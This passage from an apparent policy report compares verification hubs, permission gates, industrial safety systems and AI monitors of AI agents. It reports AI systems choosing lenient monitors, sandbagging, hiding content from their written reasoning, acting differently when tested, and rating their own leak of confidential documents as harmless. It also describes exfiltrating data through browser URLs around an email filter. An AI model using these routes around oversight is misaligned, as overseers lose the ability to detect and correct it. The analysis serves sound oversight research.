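A receipt can prove that AgentBound applied the rules to the information it had, but the information might be false. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) tries to reduce this risk in *Governing Actions, Not Agents* by having separate sources vouch for the facts. The approach follows the example of a pharmacy, which will not dispense a controlled drug without a valid prescription from a licensed doctor, however good the doctor's reasoning.

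Suppose an agent wants to deploy new software. It declares this intention to a hub, which gives it a unique identifier and a list of the evidence it needs. The agent then gets a signed statement from a testing service, a code-review service and a security scanner. Each statement carries the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent cannot forge the evidence or reuse it for another action. The hub checks the signatures and applies a fixed rule. In the paper's example, the hub allows the deployment only if the tests pass and cover at least 80 percent of the code, two reviewers have approved the code, no comments remain unresolved, and the scan finds no serious vulnerabilities.

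This design is harder to corrupt than a single checkpoint with one set of inputs, because no one party supplies everything the decision is based on. Its independence depends on who runs the sources. A software company could own all three services in the example, but a hospital would find it harder to control the government register that confirms a doctor's licence.

Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges three limits. The hub can verify that a source signed a statement, but not that the statement is true. An agent could also break a harmful plan into steps that are each permissible. Finally, someone has to decide which actions require several statements, since gathering them would be too slow and costly for routine work.

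Both designs also still use human reviewers. AgentBound sends uncertain actions to a person, and Salfeld-Nebgen's rule counts two approvals as evidence. A signed statement can show that two colleagues clicked "approve", but not that either read the code. Approval fatigue could therefore undermine such a system even when every signature is valid.

### The two boundaries

A checkpoint cannot stop an action that never reaches it. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) distinguishes between what a system can do and what its governance covers. Suppose an agent can send email, search a database and browse the web, and a filter checks its emails for private data. The agent could still leak private data from the database by encoding it in a web address and opening that address in the browser, because the filter checks only emails.

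Adding more filters may not close the gap. McCann relies on Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour will comply with a given policy. McCann therefore gives the agent's code no direct means of acting. The code can only submit requests in a fixed format, and a single gate carries out or refuses each one. The gate only has to check whether the request has the right permissions, which a computer can always decide, rather than predict what the program will do.

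Observing a system, for McCann, is not the same as governing it. A monitor that can only watch cannot prevent anything, and one that can block actions has become a gate. Small gaps in a monitor's coverage also add up. If it covers 99 percent of actions, the chance that at least one of *n* actions falls outside its coverage is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance that the monitor misses at least one action is 63 percent for 100 actions and over 99.99 percent for 1,000. The calculation treats actions as independent, but a real agent often repeats the same few kinds of action. A missed action may also be harmless. Still, these figures are a good reason not to judge a monitor of busy agents by its average coverage.

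The claim that observers do not govern is too strong outside software. Hurwicz's voters cannot block a corrupt act, but the prospect of losing office may deter an official from committing one. An inspectorate that can only publish its findings might change how the benefits agency treats the next claimant, and the agency can pay arrears to the previous one. Observation is much weaker protection when the harm is irreversible, as when an agent sends private data to a stranger.

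McCann and Sawaf both want a gate that every action must pass, but they disagree about where to put it. Sawaf wants it to be separate from the system so that the provider cannot control it. McCann builds it into the system because separate monitors and logs can stop matching what the system does. The provider could still fully control a built-in gate that covers every action, and a fully independent outside layer could still miss actions taken in the web browser. As a compromise, the developer could build the gate, and an outside body could write some of its rules and audit its records.

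Simple checks need not cause delays. McCann measured a median of 0.23 milliseconds for an action that passed through the gate and 0.24 for one that did not, so the gate added no measurable delay. But that gate checked permissions, while Sawaf's layer would also have to judge whether advice is false or content is harmful. Those judgments take longer, and fixed rules can't be relied on to make them. McCann's method would also require developers to rebuild most existing agent software.

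McCann leaves legitimacy and democratic participation out of the paper's scope, and stresses that a gate with a bad policy will enforce it perfectly. In the benefits agency, the gate could guarantee that no refusal letter goes out without a caseworker's approval and a matching tax record. But if someone had entered last year's income limit, the gate would apply that limit to every claimant, and an auditor who reran the decisions under the same policy would find them all correct.

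## Industrial plants that separate safety systems from control systems

Chemical plants had built-in checks long before anyone proposed them for AI agents. One set of instruments, the *basic process control system*, runs the process. Another, the *safety instrumented system*, monitors the process for danger and shuts it down if necessary. The same company usually owns both, so these plants are a good test of how much technical separation can achieve without organisational separation.

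### How the two systems work

Suppose a chemical reactor runs a reaction that gives off heat. The control system reads the temperature and adjusts a cooling valve to keep it near 80 degrees, where the yield is best. Above 120 degrees, the reaction can run away and burst the vessel, so the designers install a second thermometer, a small computer called a logic solver, and a separate valve on the pipe that feeds the reactor. If the second thermometer reaches 110 degrees, the logic solver closes the feed valve and the reaction dies down. *Functional safety*, from the British workplace safety regulator HSE, lists the same parts: sensors, logic, and "final elements" such as valves.

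Engineers call this kind of shutdown a *trip*. The plant normally stays in its safe state until someone resets the safety system, so the control system cannot reopen the feed on its own. Operators also have an emergency stop that works without the logic solver.

The safety system's task is much simpler than the control system's. The control system balances temperature, flow and product quality, and engineers adjust it often. The safety system only compares a few readings with fixed limits, so engineers can test it more thoroughly and rarely need to change it.

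### When the systems can share equipment

The main international standard for these systems is IEC 61511, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its first edition (IEC, 2003) set out rules on separation. The current edition of the main part dates from 2016 and was amended in 2017, according to the IEC catalogue (IEC, 2026).

The first edition did not require complete separation. A company could either build its control system to the same standard as its safety system or keep the control system separate and independent enough that the safety system would still work. The two systems could exchange information, and they could share a device if a control system failure would not compromise the safety functions.

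The rule was stricter for a device whose failure would upset the process and also weaken the protection against that upset. Suppose both systems shared one thermometer and it stuck at 80 degrees. As the reactor heated up, the control system would not increase the cooling and the safety system would not trip. A company could share such a device only if an analysis confirmed that the overall risk was acceptable. The British regulator HSE is similarly flexible about simpler safety functions, asking for independence "wherever reasonably practicable" in its inspectors' guidance, *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low/undefined safety integrity*.

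Plants differ in how far they separate safety systems from control systems. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) describes older plants with an air gap between the two, which often came from different suppliers. Newer plants increasingly put both on one network, sometimes with a shared engineering workstation, and a few run both in the same logic solver. Suppliers can build differences into the hardware and software of a combined system and have a third party certify it. But the association warns that the same people may then design, modify and maintain both systems, so sharing equipment can also make the staff less independent.

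### Safety integrity levels

The standard grades each safety function by how likely it is to fail when the plant needs it. These are the grades for functions that the plant needs only occasionally:

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure when needed | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
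| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

Level 4 is rare, and the standard advises companies to change the process or add other protection instead. Under the standard, designers also cannot assume that an ordinary control system will fail dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

Regulators also assign a failure rate to human operators. If safety depends on an operator responding to an alarm, HSE treats the operator as part of the safety system. Designers typically assume that the operator will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. They can assume a rate as low as one in a hundred only with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. For alarms that count as safety measures, the guidance recommends a simple written response that is always the same. It also recommends that companies state and verify the operator's workload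 and performance. This is close to the evidence Green wants from agencies that rely on human review.

The testers in Anthropic's experiment missed far more than one dangerous command in ten. But they had to pick out the dangerous commands from ordinary requests, whereas a plant operator has an alarm to signal that something is wrong and a written procedure to follow. An approval gate may therefore not perform as well as a good alarm, even though both rely on a person.

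### The arithmetic of common-cause failure

Suppose the reactor's control system fails dangerously 0.1 times a year, or once a decade on average, and the safety system fails to respond 1 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, the accident rate is

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year

That is one accident in 1,000 years. Now suppose that 5 percent of control failures also disable the safety system, perhaps because both use the same power supply. The safety system still has a 1 percent chance of failing in the other 95 percent of cases, so the accident rate is

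0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.00595 a year

That is about six times higher, or one accident in 168 years. In general, the accident rate is *λ*[*β* + (1 − *β*)*p*], where *λ* is the rate of dangerous control failures, *β* is the share of those failures that also disable the safety system, and *p* is the chance that the safety system fails for an unrelated reason.

| Control failures that disable both systems (*β*) | Safety system fails 1% of the time | Safety system fails 0.1% of the time |
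|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00100 | 0.00010 |
| 1% | 0.00199 | 0.00110 |
| 5% | 0.00595 | 0.00510 |
| 10% | 0.01090 | 0.01009 |

Making the safety system ten times more reliable makes accidents ten times rarer if it shares no failures with the control system, but reduces them by only about 14 percent if 5 percent of failures are shared. Even an otherwise perfect safety system would leave 0.005 accidents a year, because the shared fault would still disable it. The company would prevent more accidents by finding and replacing the shared power supply.

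This simplified calculation assumes that every unchecked control failure causes an accident and that accidents have no other cause. The 5 percent is invented, and real shares are hard to measure. Real plants also have other protection, such as relief valves that release pressure mechanically, but these can share faults with the electronics. One question in the standard is whether material that plugs a relief valve could also plug the safety system's sensors.

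### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Using several copies of a device protects well against parts that wear out at random but poorly against a software bug, since every copy has the same bug. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automation in safety-critical engineering, reports that such faults are the main concern about common-cause failure in digital nuclear controls, and that the established defence is to use different designs.

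One way to get different designs is *N-version programming*, in which separate teams each write their own version of a program and the computer takes a majority vote of the results. This would make failures extremely rare if the versions failed independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

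Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a program they had already tested extensively.

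Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas the researchers' statistics imply that independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle between them, which must be either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of the two. Versions from different universities also shared failures, so keeping the teams apart had not been enough to prevent them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to make the same error.

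Supporters of N-version programming objected that the students had not followed a rigorous development process. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the researchers answered that their programs were at least as reliable as those in their critics' published experiments, and that a NASA study using a more controlled process had also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. They had never concluded that voting was useless. In their data, voting among three versions cut failures from an average of about 700 in a million to about 40, though independent failures would have cut them to about 1. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) found a similar pattern in programs written by AI agents.

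In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption that programs fail independently at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need. For commercial aircraft, the threshold can be one failure in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years.

A safety instrumented system partly avoids this problem because it does a different and simpler job than the control system. A programmer who misunderstands how to optimise the reaction may still write a correct check that the temperature is below 110 degrees. But if the designers were wrong about the temperature at which the reaction runs away, the check will be wrong however well the programmer writes it.

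### Simplex and runtime assurance

An aircraft cannot safely shut down in flight. The *Simplex architecture*, which *GURU* credits to the computer scientist Lui Sha, has a backup that takes over instead. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes its three parts: an advanced controller that normally runs the machine, a simpler baseline controller that serves as the backup, and a decision module that switches to the backup when necessary. The advanced controller may use machine learning that nobody can fully verify. Engineers certify the other two parts in advance, so safety should not depend on the advanced controller being free of bugs.

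The switch has to happen while the backup can still prevent an accident. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on self-driving cars, calls the states from which the backup can always do this the *recovery region*. For a car approaching a wall at speed *v*, with distance *d* left and maximum braking *a*, the condition is

*v*² ≤ 2*ad*

A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If the decision module waits until the car is 20 metres from a wall, a crash is already unavoidable. The module also needs some margin for delays and wet roads.

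*Runtime assurance* is a broader name for systems that monitor a machine as it runs and alter unsafe commands. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how one such system saved a student pilot in May 2016. The student passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 fighter over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft saw the dive and radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the time of the third call, the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

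The instructor was independent of the student's aircraft and saw the problem clearly and in time. But the instructor could only give advice, which the unconscious student could not act on, whereas the collision system had the authority to fly the plane.

Newer systems can intervene more gently. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a system that gradually blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre as the aircraft nears a limit. In all 14 test scenarios, flown over five flights in a modified F-16, the system kept the aircraft within set limits on altitude, position and g-force, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The flights are good evidence that the limits hold against a difficult human pilot, but the developers ran the tests themselves and did not test the system with an AI pilot.

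### Doer and checker in self-driving cars

Self-driving cars can use a similar arrangement called *doer/checker*. The doer plans the car's path and the checker blocks any path that breaks a safety rule, such as one that passes too close to an obstacle. On the blog Safe Autonomy (2019), the engineer Philip Koopman warns against letting the doer override the checker, because a malfunctioning doer could then override it on any unsafe path. Designers may be tempted to allow overrides because a simple checker is cautious and might keep the car out of a narrow alley that the doer could drive through safely.

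Koopman suggests imagining that the doer is malicious and knows every detail of the design. If it could cause an accident despite the checker, then safety depends on the doer too, and engineers must build it to a high standard. Many designs would fail this test. For instance, a checker might treat a regular signal from the doer as proof that the doer is healthy, but a timer can keep sending that signal after most of the doer's software has crashed.

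Perception is harder to check than planning. A checker can calculate whether a path leaves two metres around a pedestrian, but only if the pedestrian is on its list of obstacles. If that list comes from the doer's cameras and image-recognition software, the checker will miss anyone the doer misses. Separate sensors would help, as a separate thermometer does in the reactor. But recognising pedestrians is much more complicated than reading a temperature, so the checker would lose some of the simplicity that makes it trustworthy.

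### Costs

A separate safety system can stop a plant when nothing is wrong. Suppose each of two temperature sensors gives a false alarm once in ten years. If either one can trip the plant, it will shut down falsely about once in five years. If both must agree, false shutdowns will be much rarer, but one dead sensor will prevent a necessary trip. A company can instead install three sensors and require any two to agree, but it must buy and maintain the third. The standard requires designers to specify the highest acceptable rate of false trips.

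The company also has to test equipment it hopes never to use. A valve that has been open for months may have seized without anyone noticing. If this happens about once in 50 years and the company tests the valve every year, each fault will go unnoticed for six months on average. The valve will then be out of action about 1 percent of the time (0.02 × 0.5). Testing every two years would halve the work but leave the valve out of action about 2 percent of the time.

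Duplicating software can be even more expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the cost of *N* independent versions at about *N* times the cost of one, although AI has made writing programs much cheaper. Some designs save money by using only two versions and stopping when the two disagree. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red in that case, which is safe but makes trains wait.

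### Defining danger in advance

For each safety function, the standard requires designers to define a safe state, the readings that trigger a trip, and how quickly the system must respond. The F-16 system needs a model of how the aircraft moves, a precise limit and a backup manoeuvre. Engineers can provide these because they understand the physics of a reactor or an aircraft fairly well. Even so, a safe state can be hard to define. For example, it may be safe for any one unit to release gas to a flare, but several units releasing gas at once may overload it.

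Some dangers from AI agents are similarly easy to define, such as writing files outside a sandbox. But no sensor measures whether medical advice is misleading, and a checker that judged this would be much harder to verify than one that checks a temperature limit.

The benefits agency could install a trip that stops all refusal letters if the refusal rate in a district doubles within a week. That might catch a corrupted data file, but not a model that had wrongly refused the same small group of claimants since its first day. The agency would also have to decide what to do during a shutdown. If it stopped processing claims, people would miss their rent. Paying everyone provisionally might be safer for claimants, but the agency might have to recover some of the money later.

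### Two systems with one owner

The company that profits from the reactor's chemical also pays for its safety system. It chooses the trip points within limits the regulator accepts, and its staff do the tests. Under the standard's first edition, a team had to assess the safety system before the hazards were present, and it had to be given any relevant information it asked for. But the team needed only one senior member from outside the project's design team, who could be a colleague from another department. Outside certifiers may approve the equipment and government inspectors may visit, but neither is present when the temperature reaches 110 degrees.

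Even when one company owns both systems, the safety system can stop the process in seconds without a manager's permission. This seriously challenges Sawaf's view that a check must be outside both the company and the system. For a danger that engineers can specify and test, technical separation can provide much of the protection.

The owner can weaken that protection. Engineers sometimes need to bypass a safety function to test it, and a manager who is losing money to false trips may be tempted to leave the bypass on. The standard requires designers to specify how a bypass will be cleared and suggests an alarm while it is active, but the company's own staff must respond to that alarm. An inspector who could see the bypass records and test results would be useful even without any control over the plant.

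A chemical company also has its own reasons to want the safety system to work, because an explosion would destroy its plant and might kill its staff. The benefits agency has less to lose from a wrongful refusal, which may save it money if the claimant never appeals.

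## AI models that monitor other AI models

No simple sensor can detect a backdoor in an AI agent's code or a secret in its emails, so developers use a second AI model to check the first. According to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), AI companies, third-party organisations and governments already use such monitors when they train, test and deploy AI systems.

### How a monitor works

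An automated monitor reads a record of an agent's commands, messages and results. It may also read the agent's *chain of thought*, the text in which many models work through a problem before they act. The monitor then gives the agent's behaviour a suspicion score or a verdict. If the score is above a threshold, the software can block the action, stop the agent or send the case to a person.

Monitors can read a whole session at once or go through it step by step. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites a study by Kale and colleagues in which this choice of method mattered more than how much the researchers told the monitor. With a good method, a weaker model could monitor a stronger agent. The benchmark paper also cites a comparison of fourteen openly available safety models, which differed widely in the share of harmful cases they caught. Larger models did no better than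 smaller ones.

Companies can combine several monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with probes of the agent's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it works. A model then reviews the agent's behaviour, an investigating agent follows up, a further automated investigation takes place, and people are the final stage.

### What makes a monitor separate

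An agent that reviews its own work in the same conversation is the least independent kind of monitor. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions for risk or correctness. The models tended to be more lenient when an action was presented as something they had just done than when it appeared in a new conversation.

In one test, models rated their own fixes to software. When they saw a fix in a new conversation, there was a 99 percent chance that they would rate a randomly chosen working fix above a broken one. This fell to 92 percent when they were asked for the rating in a follow-up question, and to 89 percent when they wrote and rated the fix in one response. In another test, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself.

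Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference to the bias, which came mainly from the action's place in the conversation. Developers can therefore avoid much of the bias by copying the action into a new conversation. They may miss it if they test the monitor only on other models' actions, where it is often weak or absent.

Running the monitor in a new conversation may therefore matter more than choosing one from a different developer. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) similarly found that a judge from the same model family as the writer did not favour that family's text.

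Who chooses the monitor also matters. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models given a choice between an AI monitor and a human one often chose the AI, citing its efficiency. When the researchers added junior, senior and lead human reviewers, the junior reviewer and the AI were the two most common choices. The researchers concluded that the models preferred whichever monitor seemed most lenient. An agent should therefore not choose its own monitor, and the same concern applies to a company that chooses the monitor for its own product.

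AI companies choose their own monitors. OpenAI used its GPT-5.4 Thinking model to review its internal coding agents and sent suspicious cases to people, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. After several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. In both cases, the company employed the people in charge, supplied the monitor and decided what to publish. Using another developer's model would have changed only who supplied the monitor.

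### Shared mistakes

A second model adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, measured how often two models gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. On one set of questions, they did so 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Agreement was higher among more accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture.

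*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, measured the similarity between models, taking account of their correct answers and the probabilities they assign to each option. It found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and that models' mistakes became more similar as models became more capable.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap in errors. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it.

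These studies used exam questions or similar tasks, and monitoring may be different. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) tested 24 monitors from nine model families on 1,375 short programs, 172 of which contained a deliberate backdoor. Each monitor received a score from 0 to 1 for how well it detected the backdoors at false-alarm rates of up to 10 percent. The best monitor scored 0.803, while random guessing would score 0.05.

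Jha then paired monitors and compared partners of similar skill. Pairs from different model families scored about 0.008 lower than pairs from the same family, a difference that chance could explain. Picking the most skilled monitor worked better than looking for variety. On new attacks, the best single monitor scored 0.733, compared with 0.723 for the best panel of three that Jha had selected in advance. Changing one model's instructions more than tripled its score.

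Jha explains the result by splitting a monitor's score on a program into two parts:

*s* = *λd* + *e*

Here *d* is how easy the backdoor is to detect, *λ* is how well the monitor responds to that, and *e* is the monitor's own error. Two good monitors agree largely because they both find the real backdoors. Poor monitors disagree because they make different errors, so a company that chooses the monitors that disagree most may end up with bad ones.

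The study tested only fairly small open models as monitors, on a single-step programming task, and its data could not rule out a small benefit from mixing families. An earlier version of the analysis found that monitors from the same family agreed significantly more, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after Jha added two monitors.

Jha also tested whether a second monitor should come from a different family than the first. Whether a monitor should come from a different family than the agent is a separate question, on which Jha cites Pinto (2026), who found that a trained monitor's performance did depend on the family of the model it was monitoring. An outside inspectorate should therefore test its monitor on each company's models. It may also face an awkward choice if the most skilled monitor available is made by the company it inspects.

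### Problems that a single record cannot show

Suppose a benefits agency's model rejects a claim partly because of the claimant's surname. The file may contain a plausible reason, so a monitor that reads it will find nothing wrong. Someone has to run the same claim again with a different surname to expose the problem.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, studies problems of this kind, which include *sandbagging*, when a model deliberately performs below its ability. The best possible accuracy for a monitor that sees only one run is

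½ + ½ × TV

The total variation distance (TV) measures how different the records of good and bad systems look. It is 0 if they look identical and 1 if they never overlap. If TV is 0.4, for example, no monitor, however capable, can be more than 70 percent accurate. Accuracy here is the average of the monitor's accuracy on good systems and its accuracy on bad ones, so guessing scores 50 percent.

Real monitors did worse than this limit. In one test, TV was 1 and a 20-line program got every case right, but nine AI monitors averaged 60.9 percent. In another, monitors that had to imagine a second run scored 50.4 percent, while applying the same rule to a real second run gave 90 percent. An inspectorate that can check claims with a second run could therefore find problems that a much better model would miss if it saw only the logs.

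Xu's own work also shows the danger of relying on AI approval. Two leading AI models judged an early version of the benchmark to be sound, but a simple statistical test then revealed a bias that invalidated three of the findings.

### Why useful signals may fade

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitorability depends on the system as well as the monitor, so oversight can get worse even if the monitor stays the same.

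*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and other organisations, called AI models' written reasoning a unique opportunity for safety but warned that it was imperfect and might be fragile. A model might not write down the reasoning that matters.

In *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 AISI report, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. For example, models might do more of their reasoning internally, store memories in a form people can't read, or recognise tests and behave differently in them. The report describes monitoring actions alone as a baseline that works when the harm is obvious but is not sufficient. Methods that examine a model's internal workings are promising, but most are not yet mature enough to replace monitoring of written reasoning.

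The experts disagreed about whether internal reasoning would replace written reasoning, and whether monitoring actions and blocking suspicious ones could prevent enough harm. AISI said in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that existing techniques largely worked well for current systems.

By December, AISI was more worried. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the results. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only 6-minute problems, approximately. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their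 written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over very long texts.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Better basic training and some architecture changes improved models' ability to reason without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over what they wrote. OpenAI cautions that these two abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability.

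These findings complicate the case for outside observers, because a regulator could have its own staff, budget and monitor and still depend on the developer to build a model whose reasoning is readable. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body, acknowledges that technical and commercial pressures could end the opportunity to monitor models by reading their reasoning. The 2025 position paper asked developers to report on monitorability. When researchers said that Astra reasoned less in visible text, *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the position paper.

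### Evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In 96 percent of cases in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its results will make it look safer than it is in ordinary use.

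The 96 percent figure does not show how often this happens, because a model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour, and Anthropic encourages Claude to behave the same either way. Anthropic's own audit used a stricter measure. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43 percent of the audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to an actual choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

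Reading a model's chain of thought may not reveal whether it knows it is being tested, since Anthropic found that an earlier model, Mythos 5, did not always put this awareness into words. Monitoring ordinary use partly helps, because the behaviour it records has real consequences. But models may react to being monitored too. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

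### Scientist AI

Most monitors are general-purpose models, and some people worry that a very capable one could have goals of its own and side with the agent it monitors. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to avoid this by building a monitor without goals. His nonprofit, LawZero, is developing a "Scientist AI" that would predict what will happen without preferring any outcome. LawZero argues that even an AI with a deep understanding of the world need not want to change it.

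Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) describes the Scientist AI as a guardrail that would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high.

The estimate depends on which theory of the situation is correct. Suppose the evidence gives a 90 percent chance to a theory on which an action has a 0.1 percent risk of harm, and a 10 percent chance to one on which the risk is 30 percent. The average risk is

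0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0309

or about 3 percent. A system that blocks actions with a risk above 5 percent would allow this one. A more cautious system would notice that a plausible theory puts the risk at 30 percent, and block it. A paper that Bengio co-wrote, listed by the research institute Mila, develops this idea. It searches for theories that are both cautious and plausible, and uses them to calculate an upper bound on the risk while the agent is running.

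LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2026) announced the latest result, a mathematical framework for an AI that makes honest predictions without pursuing goals. Bengio had already told Fortune (2026) he was "very confident" that people could build AI systems without hidden goals.

Critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory. A proof about an ideal predictor applies to a real model only as far as that model meets the proof's assumptions, and checking this may be hard. Critics also argue that leading models are improving so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter. A predictor much less capable than the agent may fail to predict the consequences of the agent's actions, or block so many harmless actions that companies stop using it.

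The proposal would also leave humans in control. An AI company that ran the Scientist AI and chose how much risk to accept would still have its own goals, even if the monitor had none.

### Compute, delay and false alarms

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, found that a weak monitor was better at overseeing a strong agent when it had more computing power to reason with, especially if it could also read the agent's chain of thought. Developers could also make monitoring easier by replacing the agent with a smaller model that reasons for longer. The smaller model would match the larger one's ability but cost more to run.

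Some ways of reducing computation make monitoring worse. Asking an agent to rate its own action in the same conversation lets the computer reuse work it has already done, but Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias in this arrangement.

How soon a monitor can catch a problem depends on whether it checks an agent's actions before or after they happen. The OpenAI system built on GPT-5.4 reviewed tens of millions of sessions in about five months and rated the severity of each within 30 minutes of its end, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. That leaves time to stop a refusal letter due to go out the next morning, but not to prevent an agent from deleting a database. Blocking actions before they happened was still a long-term aim for that system, but Claude Code's classifier already does this at its approval gate.

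False alarms can be more expensive than the computing power a monitor uses, because people have to investigate them. Suppose an agent runs a million sessions, 100 of which are harmful. A monitor that catches 90 percent of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones will produce 90 real alerts and 9,999 false ones. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, checking them all would take about 1,680 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. More than 99 percent of the alerts would be false, so the reviewer might well develop approval fatigue.

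| | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first monitor | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After a second monitor | 81 | 500 | 14% |

The second row assumes that another monitor rechecks every alert, keeps 90 percent of the real ones and dismisses 95 percent of the false ones. This cuts the reviewer's work to about 97 hours but misses nine more harmful sessions. If the two monitors tend to wrongly flag the same harmless behaviour, the second will dismiss fewer false alerts and save less time.

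These numbers are invented, and real error rates are hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of harmful sessions. AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms when detecting cheating in its own tests, then checked it against examples people had found by hand. It still treats the monitor's count as a minimum.

### Who sets the threshold

No human team could read tens of millions of sessions within half an hour of their ending. When work moves this fast, the practical alternative to an automated monitor is usually to check a small sample or nothing.

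People still have to decide what the monitor should look for and how cautious it should be. If *p* is the probability that an action is harmful, *H* the cost of allowing a harmful action and *C* the cost of blocking a harmless one, the expected cost of allowing the action is *pH* and the expected cost of blocking it is (1 − *p*)*C*. Blocking is better when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose the benefits agency's monitor estimates the probability that a refusal is wrong and holds doubtful letters for a caseworker. If sending a wrongful refusal is 49 times as bad as delaying a correct one, the monitor should hold every letter with more than a 2 percent chance of being wrong. If it is only 9 times as bad, the threshold rises to 10 percent, and the agency sends more wrongful refusals.

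Even a model that estimates *p* more accurately cannot determine how bad it is for someone to lose a month's income. The agency may prefer the higher threshold because it saves caseworkers' time. Parliament or the inspectorate could set the threshold instead and check samples of the letters that went out, while the agency kept running the monitor.

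## Pollution auditors and bank examiners: pay, assignment and rotation

If an inspectorate checks samples of refusal letters, someone has to choose and pay its inspectors. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India where outside auditors measure the pollution from factories, economists tested how much it matters who chooses and pays the auditors.

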